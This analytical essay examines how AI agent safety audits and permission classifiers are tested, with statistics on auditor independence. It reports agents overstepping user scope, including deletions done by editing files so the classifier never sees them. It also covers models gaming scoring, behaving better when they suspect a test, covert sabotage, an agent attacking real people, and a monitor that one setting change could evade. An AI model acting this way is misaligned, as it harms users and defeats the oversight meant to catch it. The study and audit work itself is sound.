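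The second stage exists to reduce interruptions. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% miss rate therefore partly reflects a judgment about how much inconvenience users will tolerate.

Anthropic does not give the number of misses. If it was 9 of 52, the exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The fast filter's 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, so the percentages may be averages over repeated runs, which would make this interval only approximate. The 0.4% is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from nearly 200 times as many actions.

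The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that looked normal to everyone. If the classifier also tends to miss the actions that people miss, its miss rate across all overeager actions is higher than 17%.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete branches of code, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many targets they could cover and how much was at stake. For example, a request might name the job to cancel or say only that some stale jobs "could use attention". Each request had an answer key listing the permitted targets, and nearby were similar targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

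Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated test environments with auto mode on. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the permitted targets. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 20%.

File edits account for a large part of the misses. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often opened the file that listed the objects and removed the entry. All 51 unsafe edits of this kind went ahead, because file edits inside the project skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts them on the grounds that developers can review them through version control, which records every change to a file. That works for source code, but reversing an edit later may not help if a live system has already acted on the file.

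The exemption explains only some of the misses, because the classifier also let through 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it, a miss rate of 70%.

### What each figure supports

Ji and colleagues rightly think their result does not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic measured overreach that its own staff had noticed during normal work, while the outside test used vague requests and forbidden targets that closely resembled permitted ones. The miss rate a customer should expect depends on its own mix of these cases, so neither figure can be applied directly. If one in ten of a customer's dangerous actions resembled those in the outside test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the miss rate would be about 23%. With an even split, it would be 49%.

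The outside test is still relevant to Anthropic's claims. Anthropic lists "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" among the requests where auto mode should stop an agent from guessing the target, and two of the four kinds of task in the outside test are of this sort. Anthropic had also examined its own misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. Deliberately ambiguous requests would trigger that error far more often than ordinary work does, so one would expect a much higher miss rate in the outside test.

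Some details of the test could have affected the 81% miss rate. Another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe. A person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44, and reversing the six disputed ones would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. The command-line tools were simulated, and Ji and colleagues say that a missing command led the agent to edit files. In a workplace where the commands are available, fewer unsafe actions might involve editing files.

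A more serious objection is that the answer key relies on unstated rules. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. They found 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that they meant only their own files, and no classifier could have known that.

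It is therefore unfair to count every miss as a failure to recognise a plain violation. But a cautious safeguard could still have stopped to ask. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the agent makes an error if it guesses whose files to delete and goes ahead, even if the guess was reasonable.

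In the new run, Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%. Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the classifier, so the comparable earlier figure is 70%, not 81%. The difference could easily be due to chance, since 13 of 24 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 33% to 74%. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, the classifier approved 10 the first time and 16 the second. The agent was also a newer model, so the 24 actions were not a repeat of the earlier 91. The classifier also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that it could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

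Yang and colleagues then added to each request one statement of its limits, such as deleting only files in the development area that belonged to a named person and project. On the same 24 actions, the classifier's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When the three agents redid the tasks from the beginning with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

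A vendor could therefore find no unsafe actions in these 128 tasks by writing careful requests, or dozens by writing vague ones. Which result is closer to real use depends on how customers phrase their requests, which neither study measured. The added statements were also perfect by design because the researchers derived them from the answer key, whereas a busy user would leave things out.

The published miss rates for auto mode show how much the choice of cases matters, although changes to the product between tests also account for some of the differences.

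| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach that Anthropic staff noticed, March | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions, April | 142 | 81% |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed, April | 91 | 70% |
| Commands planted in front of paid testers, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed, November | 24 | 54% |
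| The November actions, with the limits stated | 24 | 8% |

Anthropic's August announcement does not mention the independent test, but it describes changes that give the classifier more of the context it lacked. The classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. It is also now designed never to approve sending secrets or code to outside parties.

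None of these changes makes the classifier check every file edit. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), which tested Claude Code 2.1.288, reports that the classifier still doesn't check file operations the product already allows inside the working directory.

The users have changed as well. Anthropic's March figures came from its own employees, who were probably better than most people at instructing an agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Extending a safeguard from a vendor's own staff to everyone changes the mix of cases, even if the software stays the same.

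### Why vendors use synthetic cases

Testing only on real traffic would avoid many of these problems. Trębacz and colleagues used real traffic to measure how often OpenAI's Auto-review approved actions that users had approved, but they measured safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, a vendor needs to test it on 299 independent dangerous actions and have it catch them all. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, finding that many means searching about three million actions, and someone has to recognise the dangerous ones without relying on the safeguard being tested. Anthropic had 52 real cases, so even if the safeguard had caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 5.6% at the same confidence level.

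Synthetic cases solve the shortage, but they contain only what their writers thought of. They can make a safeguard look better than it is if they are too easy to judge. An attempt to post passwords to an unknown website, for example, is easier to judge than a deletion that the user only partly requested. Synthetic cases can also make a safeguard look worse than it is if they are designed to defeat it. Apollo Research built its attacks on auto mode to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic warns against treating the resulting 7% miss rate as the rate on real traffic. It considers the attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

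A high share of dangerous cases also distorts other figures. More than half of the actions in Ji and colleagues' test were unsafe, which is useful for studying misses but does not show how often real sessions go wrong. The permitted actions were also unusual because they closely resembled forbidden ones. That may be why auto mode wrongly blocked 20% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary actions at Anthropic.

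Vendors can combine the two sources by using real traffic to estimate how often each situation arises and staged cases to test how the agent behaves in it. Suppose customers ask the invented vendor's agent to delete records in bulk in one session out of 200. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain about 15 such requests. Even if all 15 went well, the error rate for bulk deletion could still be as high as 18%. If the staff instead staged 600 different requests on dummy data, with checks that would catch every unsafe action, and found none, the upper bound would be 0.5%.

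That lower bound applies to real customers only if the staged requests are as vague, hurried and full of odd exceptions as theirs. To help check this, the staff can see whether the agent asks as many questions and makes as many small mistakes in the 15 real sessions as in the staged ones, since those events are common enough to compare.

### Models that suspect a test

Another drawback of staged cases is that the agent may notice they are staged. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.

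The figure shows that the model rarely treated these tests as unquestionably real, but not that its suspicion made it behave better. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The figure also does not measure how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it did so in 96% of real sessions too, suspicion would not make the tests unrepresentative.

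Anthropic's own figure for the model is lower because it counts only cases in which awareness of a test was connected to an actual choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for these cases with tools that read a model's internal activity. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers would need that estimate to correct the audit's result.

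Researchers can measure the effect by changing only the model's reason for suspicion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which the model could cheat on a task. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

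A model that rarely cheats in tests built to tempt it may not cheat as rarely in ordinary tasks. Across a set of such test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scoring system in an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression was that outside the purpose-built tests it exploited such flaws about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and its author calls it very tentative.

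A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In 12 of 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It carried out covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These groups are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 8 runs without writing it down.

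AISI recommends treating a model's misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which a vendor might otherwise use as a reason to discount the result. The advice follows an incident in AISI's own tests in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

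An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a clean result than to discount a bad one. Suppose the vendor's agent suspects a test in 96% of staged sessions and 10% of real ones, and that suspicion cuts its rate of unsafe actions to a fifth, roughly as in peralice's experiment. Its real rate would then be about four times its staged rate, and the bound of 0.5% on bulk deletions would rise to 2%. The vendor's main audit avoids this problem because its staff read real customer sessions after the fact.

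### Training close to the test

A vendor can also make its test cases less representative by training the agent on similar ones. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, this improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model on a different task, advising people on their ethical dilemmas, also reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test, to about zero.

The second route gives better evidence, because the model had to apply what it had learned to an unfamiliar situation. A model that has practised on cases similar to those in the test may have improved only in the situations the test covers. The remaining harm would then be concentrated elsewhere, which is a milder form of Kaur's extreme case. A reader who sees only the two test scores can't tell the models apart.

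Developers can fit a product to a test without training a model on it. Anthropic used its set of real overeager actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to help decide what information the classifier should see. Choosing the version that scores best on a small set makes that version look better than it is. For example, if five versions each had a true miss rate of 20% and their errors were independent, the best of the five would miss only about 14% of 52 cases on average. Versions of one classifier tend to miss the same cases, so the effect on Anthropic's 17% miss rate is probably smaller, but it still favours the company.

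The usual protection is to hide some cases from everyone who works on the product, as Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs did. Kaur also recommends rewriting known test cases, such as by translating them or turning them into role-play, and adding kinds of attack the developers have not seen. If the failure rate rises sharply on the new versions, the model has learned to recognise the test's wording rather than the harm.

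The vendor with 3,000 clean sessions would have this problem if it had trained its agent on earlier sessions from the same 300 customers. To check, its staff could draw a second sample from customers whose data was not used in training. Both samples might contain no unsafe actions, so the staff should also compare how often minor mistakes occur, such as misfiled documents. If these were much more common in the second sample, the bound from the original 300 customers would not apply to the new ones.

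## Whether independence changes what an audit finds

The invented vendor's own staff sampled the 3,000 sessions, defined an unsafe action, read the transcripts and decided to announce the result. Other companies share these jobs with outsiders. For example, Trajectory Labs wrote its own attacks on Claude Code, and Anthropic paid for the test and published the outcome. Calling an audit independent therefore means little unless readers know which of these jobs outsiders did.

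### Five ways to depend on a vendor

An auditor can depend on the vendor for a salary, fees, the cases to review, the definition of an error and permission to publish. Each of these can shift the result even if everyone is honest.

Employees know how a product should work, so they may see an odd action as normal. Suppose the vendor's agent gives itself access to a shared mailbox to find a missing invoice. Someone who helped build the agent may see good problem-solving, while the customer's security officer would see unauthorised access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on setting up outside evaluators of AI, draws on forensic science to argue that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even without conscious intent. Using outside evaluators only partly solves this, because many of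 them share professional networks and ways of thinking about AI risk with the developers' staff.

Fees can bias the published results even if no evaluator changes a verdict. If ten honest evaluators differ in strictness and vendors keep rehiring those that find the fewest problems, the lenient ones will get most of the work. Banks shopped around for credit ratings in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused a package of securities the top rating, the bank took it to another.

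A company that controls the cases also decides which runs count. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a test planned for ten trials, three of which prove invalid in the rush before a launch. Instead of rerunning everything, the company reports five trials. If one of the seven valid trials had failed, the company could have left it out and still reported five clean ones. Even if none failed, five clean trials give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, compared with 26% for ten.

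Someone also has to decide whether borderline actions are unsafe. If the mailbox incident counts as unsafe, the vendor can no longer report zero unsafe errors, so staff who want to report zero have a reason to interpret the incident as harmless. UMass Chan Medical School, which charges a fee to assess systems on clinical scenarios, guards against this. According to its *Independence and Safeguards*, it locks the scenarios, the guides to expected responses and the scoring criteria before anyone reviews the system's outputs.

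Finally, vendors often decide whether an audit happens at all. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. If so, the published reviews as a group would make AI systems look safer than they are, even if each review were accurate.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes that the researchers studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers count the ability to run and continue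 tests as part of independence. But there is also a practical problem, because an evaluator that writes its own attacks and runs them through an account the vendor provides can lose that account before the next version comes out.

### Why a larger sample doesn't cure reporting bias

Suppose a customer wants to know whether the vendor's agent acts unsafely in one session in 1,000 or never. If the vendor audits 10,000 independent sessions and its staff recognise every unsafe action, the chance that they find none from the flawed agent is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. They would never find any from a perfectly safe agent, so a clean result is about 22,000 times more likely if the agent is safe than if it is flawed.

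Now let *b* be the chance that the vendor would report zero even though the sessions contained unsafe actions. For an agent with a true rate of *p* and an audit of *n* sessions, the probability of a reported zero is

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

The first term shrinks towards zero as the audit grows, but the expression never falls below *b*. The report can therefore raise the odds of safety by a factor of at most 1/*b*, however many sessions the vendor audits. For 10,000 sessions, the factor is about 20 if *b* is 5%, compared with about 22,000 if *b* were zero.

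| Sessions | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1% | *b* = 5% | *b* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 100,000 | More than 10^43 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

With a *b* of 5%, a customer who starts from even odds can never become more than about 95% confident that the agent is the safe one. The vendor could raise the customer's confidence most of the way to that limit with 10,000 sessions, and would waste any money it spent on more.

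The formula treats *b* as fixed, which suits decisions that settle a whole class of cases at once. For example, a ruling that agents may give themselves access to mailboxes removes all such incidents from the count, whether there are one or a hundred. Publishing only the best of several audits is different, because a flawed agent is less likely to show zero incidents by chance in a larger sample. If the vendor ran five audits of 3,000 sessions and published the one with the fewest incidents, the published count for the flawed agent would be zero 23% of the time, and the factor would be only 4.4. With 10,000 sessions in each audit, the factor would be about 4,400.

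Customers can trust a published zero even if the vendor would have kept quiet about a bad result, as long as the vendor runs a single audit under fixed rules. The flawed agent still has only a 0.0045% chance of a published zero in that case. A zero loses its value when the vendor can turn a bad result into a clean one, such as by rerunning the audit, redefining an error or excluding sessions.

Outsiders rarely know *b*, and a vendor can't easily prove it is low. Suppose the vendor has had 20 audits that found unsafe actions and reported all of them honestly. By the same arithmetic as for clean sessions, *b* could still be as high as 14%, which would cap the factor at about 7. Customers would also have to trust that there were only 20 such audits. The vendor can give up its discretion more easily than it can show that it has never misused it.

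Independence does not reduce the other limits on what a finding of zero unsafe errors can show. An outside auditor reading the same 3,000 sessions would face the same sampling error, and might recognise fewer unsafe actions than the vendor's staff.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that compared this system with a reformed one. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit.

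These two figures give a minimum for *b*. Even if every plant that the auditors reported was over the limit, they still passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. A clean report could therefore raise the odds that a plant was within the limit by a factor of at most 1.13, which takes the probability from 41% to no more than 44%.

The reformed system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool, had others recheck some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that exceeded the limit. The plants also cut their emissions. Since the reform changed several things together, the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

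The 88% figure is not an estimate for AI vendors. The plants needed a passing report for the regulator, whereas a vendor that audits its agent voluntarily may want to find faults before its customers do. Researchers could also measure a chimney's emissions again to get a true value, but no comparable instrument can determine whether an agent overstepped. Reports from many plants showed the auditors' habit of recording values just under the limit. A single vendor's report of zero unsafe errors can't reveal such a pattern.

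Two lessons from Gujarat still apply to AI agents. The auditors there worked for outside firms, so using an outside auditor isn't enough if the audited company picks and pays the auditor. Rechecking is also practical for agents, because a second reader chosen by someone other than the vendor could reread a random tenth of the 3,000 sessions.

### Industry-sponsored medical studies

Medical research shows a milder, less visible bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The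 conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83), although this figure comes from only six papers.

*557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* (McAvoy, 2017) reports that the sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that these checks don't capture. For instance, a sponsor can choose a question that favours its product, and the study can then answer it with sound methods. But companies choose which studies to sponsor, and if they mainly pay to test products they have good reason to believe in, some of the difference in results is not bias.

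The evidence is weaker for harms, which are the closest match to unsafe actions. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for transparency in medical research, said the review found that sponsored studies also report fewer harms. The University of Sydney (2017), where one of the reviewers worked, listed key differences only in efficacy results, overall conclusions and the agreement between the two. The ratio of 1.27 therefore shouldn't be applied to agent audits. The more useful finding for them is that a sponsored study's result can be biased even when a reader checks its methods and finds nothing wrong. A vendor's audit report could likewise pass every test of method in the earlier sections and still be biased.

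### Outside checks of AI products

The evidence on AI agents consists of individual cases. Anthropic and outside researchers each tested Claude Code's auto mode, but the outside researchers used much harder test cases, so the two tests provide little evidence about the effect of independence.

A review of Anthropic's internal monitoring is more informative, because an outsider examined the same system that the company's staff ran. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring. Anthropic could therefore have found no unsafe actions in its monitored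 traffic even if its agents had taken some outside it.

The case has no control group. A new team of Anthropic employees with three free weeks might have found the same flaws, so the benefit may have come from having new reviewers rather than from their independence.

Outside scrutiny can also change what insiders find. Preparing for METR's investigation led Anthropic to find the fourth break-in. The Gujarat plants reacted similarly, cutting their emissions under the stricter audits.

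Outsiders have interests of their own. Security researchers gain attention by breaking well-known products, and companies that sell evaluations benefit from distrust of self-assessment. But a reported failure requires less trust than a report of no failures. Others can check a failure by rerunning the attack or reading the transcript, but to check that there were none, they would have to repeat the whole audit.

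### The case for internal audits

An outsider without conflicts of interest can miss more errors than the vendor's staff would. The staff know which commands are routine, which customers have unusual permissions and where the logs have gaps. They can also read confidential material without negotiating access. Having that access helped Anthropic start searching its own evaluations within two days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack.

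METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had much less to work with when they investigated that attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site and ended up spending six. According to Charnock and colleagues, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

Speed matters because agents change often, and a vendor that updates its agent every week can't wait for an outside review each time. Forum AI sells evaluations, and its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues against relying on self-evaluation, but it still concedes that internal tests are often the fastest way to notice that a new version has become worse.

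Some companies, including OpenAI, Slingshot AI and Anthropic, have also published results that reflect badly on them. These disclosures show that the companies don't hide every bad result, but they may still hide others.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, says outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Its members have an interest in keeping their own assessments central, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways outsiders can help. They can confirm a developer's findings by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks.

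For the invented vendor, an outsider who reread some of the 3,000 sessions would be confirming the result, and one who staged new attacks would be testing it by other means. A specialist in medical records who helped define an unsafe action would be supplying expertise. The vendor could not cite that help as a check on its finding of zero unsafe actions, because the specialist would not have examined the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the errors that reviewers should look for, and this is the main risk with any finding of zero.

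According to the same report, outside work can't cover everything because few organisations are qualified to do it, full replication is expensive, and some tests can't be repeated without exposing confidential methods.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic suggest that companies can give outsiders the access that insiders have. METR said that some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so one outsider evidently learned enough about it in that time. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

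This reply largely answers the argument from knowledge. Permanent evaluators could also work faster, but the longer they stay, the more they may come to see the product as its makers do. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings. The company can also withdraw the evaluators' access unless a contract or a law prevents it.

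Internal audits are most useful when they find a fault. A fault that the vendor's staff find is as real as one that an outsider finds, and the staff can probably fix it sooner. When the staff find nothing, customers have to rely on the staff's choices about how to run the audit, and the staff's deeper knowledge of the product does not make those choices easier for customers to see.

### Proposed rules for independence

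Brundage and colleagues think internal audit teams are not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, even when they are separate from the product teams. Their rules for outside auditors overlap with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is an association of organisations that test AI.

Both sets of rules forbid fees that depend on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which would create the opposite bias. Brundage and colleagues warn that a fixed fee isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh.

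Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor would need at least ten clients to keep each within 10%, but few companies develop the most advanced models. They accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may have to take on other kinds of clients.

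A pooled fund would break the financial link between auditor and client more completely. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of the year. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations* still described a market in which the leading developers choose and pay their own evaluators. The paper proposes compulsory fees paid into a common fund, with a separately governed administrator that selects and pays the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose one.

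Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar pool, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would no longer depend on a single developer, but they could still depend on the industry. Similarly, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, still needs more money from Meta to continue, even though Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that holds the members' contracts. Compulsory fees would avoid this problem, but they require legislation.

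The rules on shareholdings differ in strictness. AEF-1 excludes people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues apply that ban most firmly to lead auditors and would let others take part if they disclose their holdings. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. An evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it, and one who left it recently may be judging former colleagues' work. If a long period would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors without leading the audit. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors rotate their inspectors or restrict where they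 can work afterward. The drawback of rotation for AI companies is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems again.

Restrictions on other paid work keep auditors from judging their own advice. If an evaluator had designed the invented vendor's permission checks, it would have a reason to overlook sessions in which the checks failed. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and *Key Institutional Considerations* would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. These restrictions are modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of American public companies from providing certain other services to their clients.

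Public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes should list any conflicts of interest that remain. A register lets readers take a conflict into account, even though it doesn't remove it, provided that someone enforces disclosure. Medical journals commonly require authors to disclose the sponsor's role in a study, but TranspariMED notes that journals often fail to enforce this requirement.

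SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard. It accepts money to cover the cost of some assessments but not others, and discloses which. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks entirely private and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't tune a model to individual tasks.

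SecureBio is describing its own conduct here, so its account needs outside checking for the same reasons as a vendor's report of zero unsafe errors. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that would inspect the quality of audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

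## What an external verifier would need to see and do

The easiest way for an outsider to check the vendor's claim of zero unsafe errors is to reread a random tenth of the 3,000 sessions its staff marked safe, which takes one person about 50 hours. If all 300 are safe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share mislabelled, so up to 28 of the 3,000 sessions could still be unsafe. The check would almost certainly expose staff who had mislabelled one session in twenty. It can't confirm a rate near 0.1%, which would take about ten times as many sessions.

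Rereading also doesn't test the vendor's definition, its list of sessions or its choice of customers, so a verifier who wants to test those has to draw a fresh sample. Finding no unsafe actions in 3,000 fresh sessions gives a bound of about 0.1%, but only if the draws are independent and the readers recognise nearly every unsafe action. Much of the work in a full verification goes into meeting these conditions.

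### Agreeing the rules first

The verifier first defines in writing what counts as unsafe, with worked examples of borderline cases. The vendor's definition covers deleting customer data or disclosing it to outsiders, so it doesn't settle whether an agent giving itself access to a shared mailbox is unsafe. The verifier can keep the vendor's definition, add a wider one and count errors under each, but must choose the definitions before anyone reads a session. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-registration, which is standard practice in science. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming results under the company's.

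The pass mark also needs to be set before the test begins. Suppose customers want evidence that fewer than one session in a thousand is unsafe. A test that allows no unsafe sessions in 2,995 would provide it. But an agent with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of that limit, would fail the test 45% of the time. A test that allows up to two unsafe sessions in 6,294 gives customers the same protection and would fail that agent only 13% of the time, but it takes about 1,050 hours of reading instead of 500. A vendor that trusts its agent may think the longer test is worth paying for, but it can't switch to the longer test after failing the shorter one.

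### Checking the list and drawing the sample

Next, the verifier needs a list of every session in a fixed period, and traces of the agent's activity that don't come from that list, such as invoices, emails in customers' inboxes or a storage system's change history. The verifier picks traces at random and checks that the session behind each one is on the list. If overnight jobs make up 20% of the agent's activity and the list omits them, a sample of 20 traces has a 99% chance of including at least one from an overnight job. If 300 traces all lead back to listed sessions, the list is missing no more than about 1% of the activity.

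METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, describes a similar check. The agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators picked 100 of its messages at random and searched the transcripts in their dataset for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in the dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the dataset captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

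The list should also cover every version of the product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one. For example, the invented vendor might run a version with wider permissions for one large customer.

Once the vendor has handed over the list and a copy of the logs, the verifier draws the sample using random numbers generated after the handover, so the vendor can't alter the chosen sessions. Drawing each session at random from the whole list also solves the clustering problem for the period sampled. The vendor's staff took their sessions in groups of ten, whereas 3,000 random draws are independent even if each customer's sessions resemble one another. Clustering matters again if anyone applies the result to new customers or to the next quarter.

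### Reading the sessions

Two readers who work for the verifier label each session without seeing the vendor's labels or each other's, because a reader who knows that the vendor's staff passed a session has a reason to pass it too. The verifier also mixes seeded cases into the sessions. Some of these should begin as real actions in a test customer's account, so that they also test whether the logs record what the agent did. If the readers together find all 60 seeded cases, the bound rises only from 0.1% to 0.105%, at 90% confidence.

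The percentage of sessions on which the readers agree is almost useless as a measure of quality here. If each reader flags two sessions, with no overlap, they agree on 99.9% of the sample but not on any unsafe action. A third person should therefore settle every session that either reader flagged.

The vendor should be able to submit evidence that could change the verdict, such as a customer's written permission for a transfer, but not vote on the outcome. Brundage and colleagues likewise want companies to have a set opportunity to correct factual errors, and want the audit record to include their objections and the auditors' answers. If three sessions remain in dispute, the verifier can publish both bounds, 0.1% if all three were safe and 0.26% if all three were unsafe.

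### Rare dangers and later versions

The verifier can test how the agent handles bulk deletions and other dangerous situations that are rare in a random sample by staging requests on dummy data, worded like real ones in the logs. The report should list these results separately, because adding hundreds of staged deletions to the random sample would change what its error rate measures.

The vendor must not see the staged requests, before or after the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in an environment where the company can't observe or influence the tests, and want companies to promise not to keep the test material or train on it. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive text planted among the test cases. If a later model can reproduce that text, it was probably trained on the test cases.

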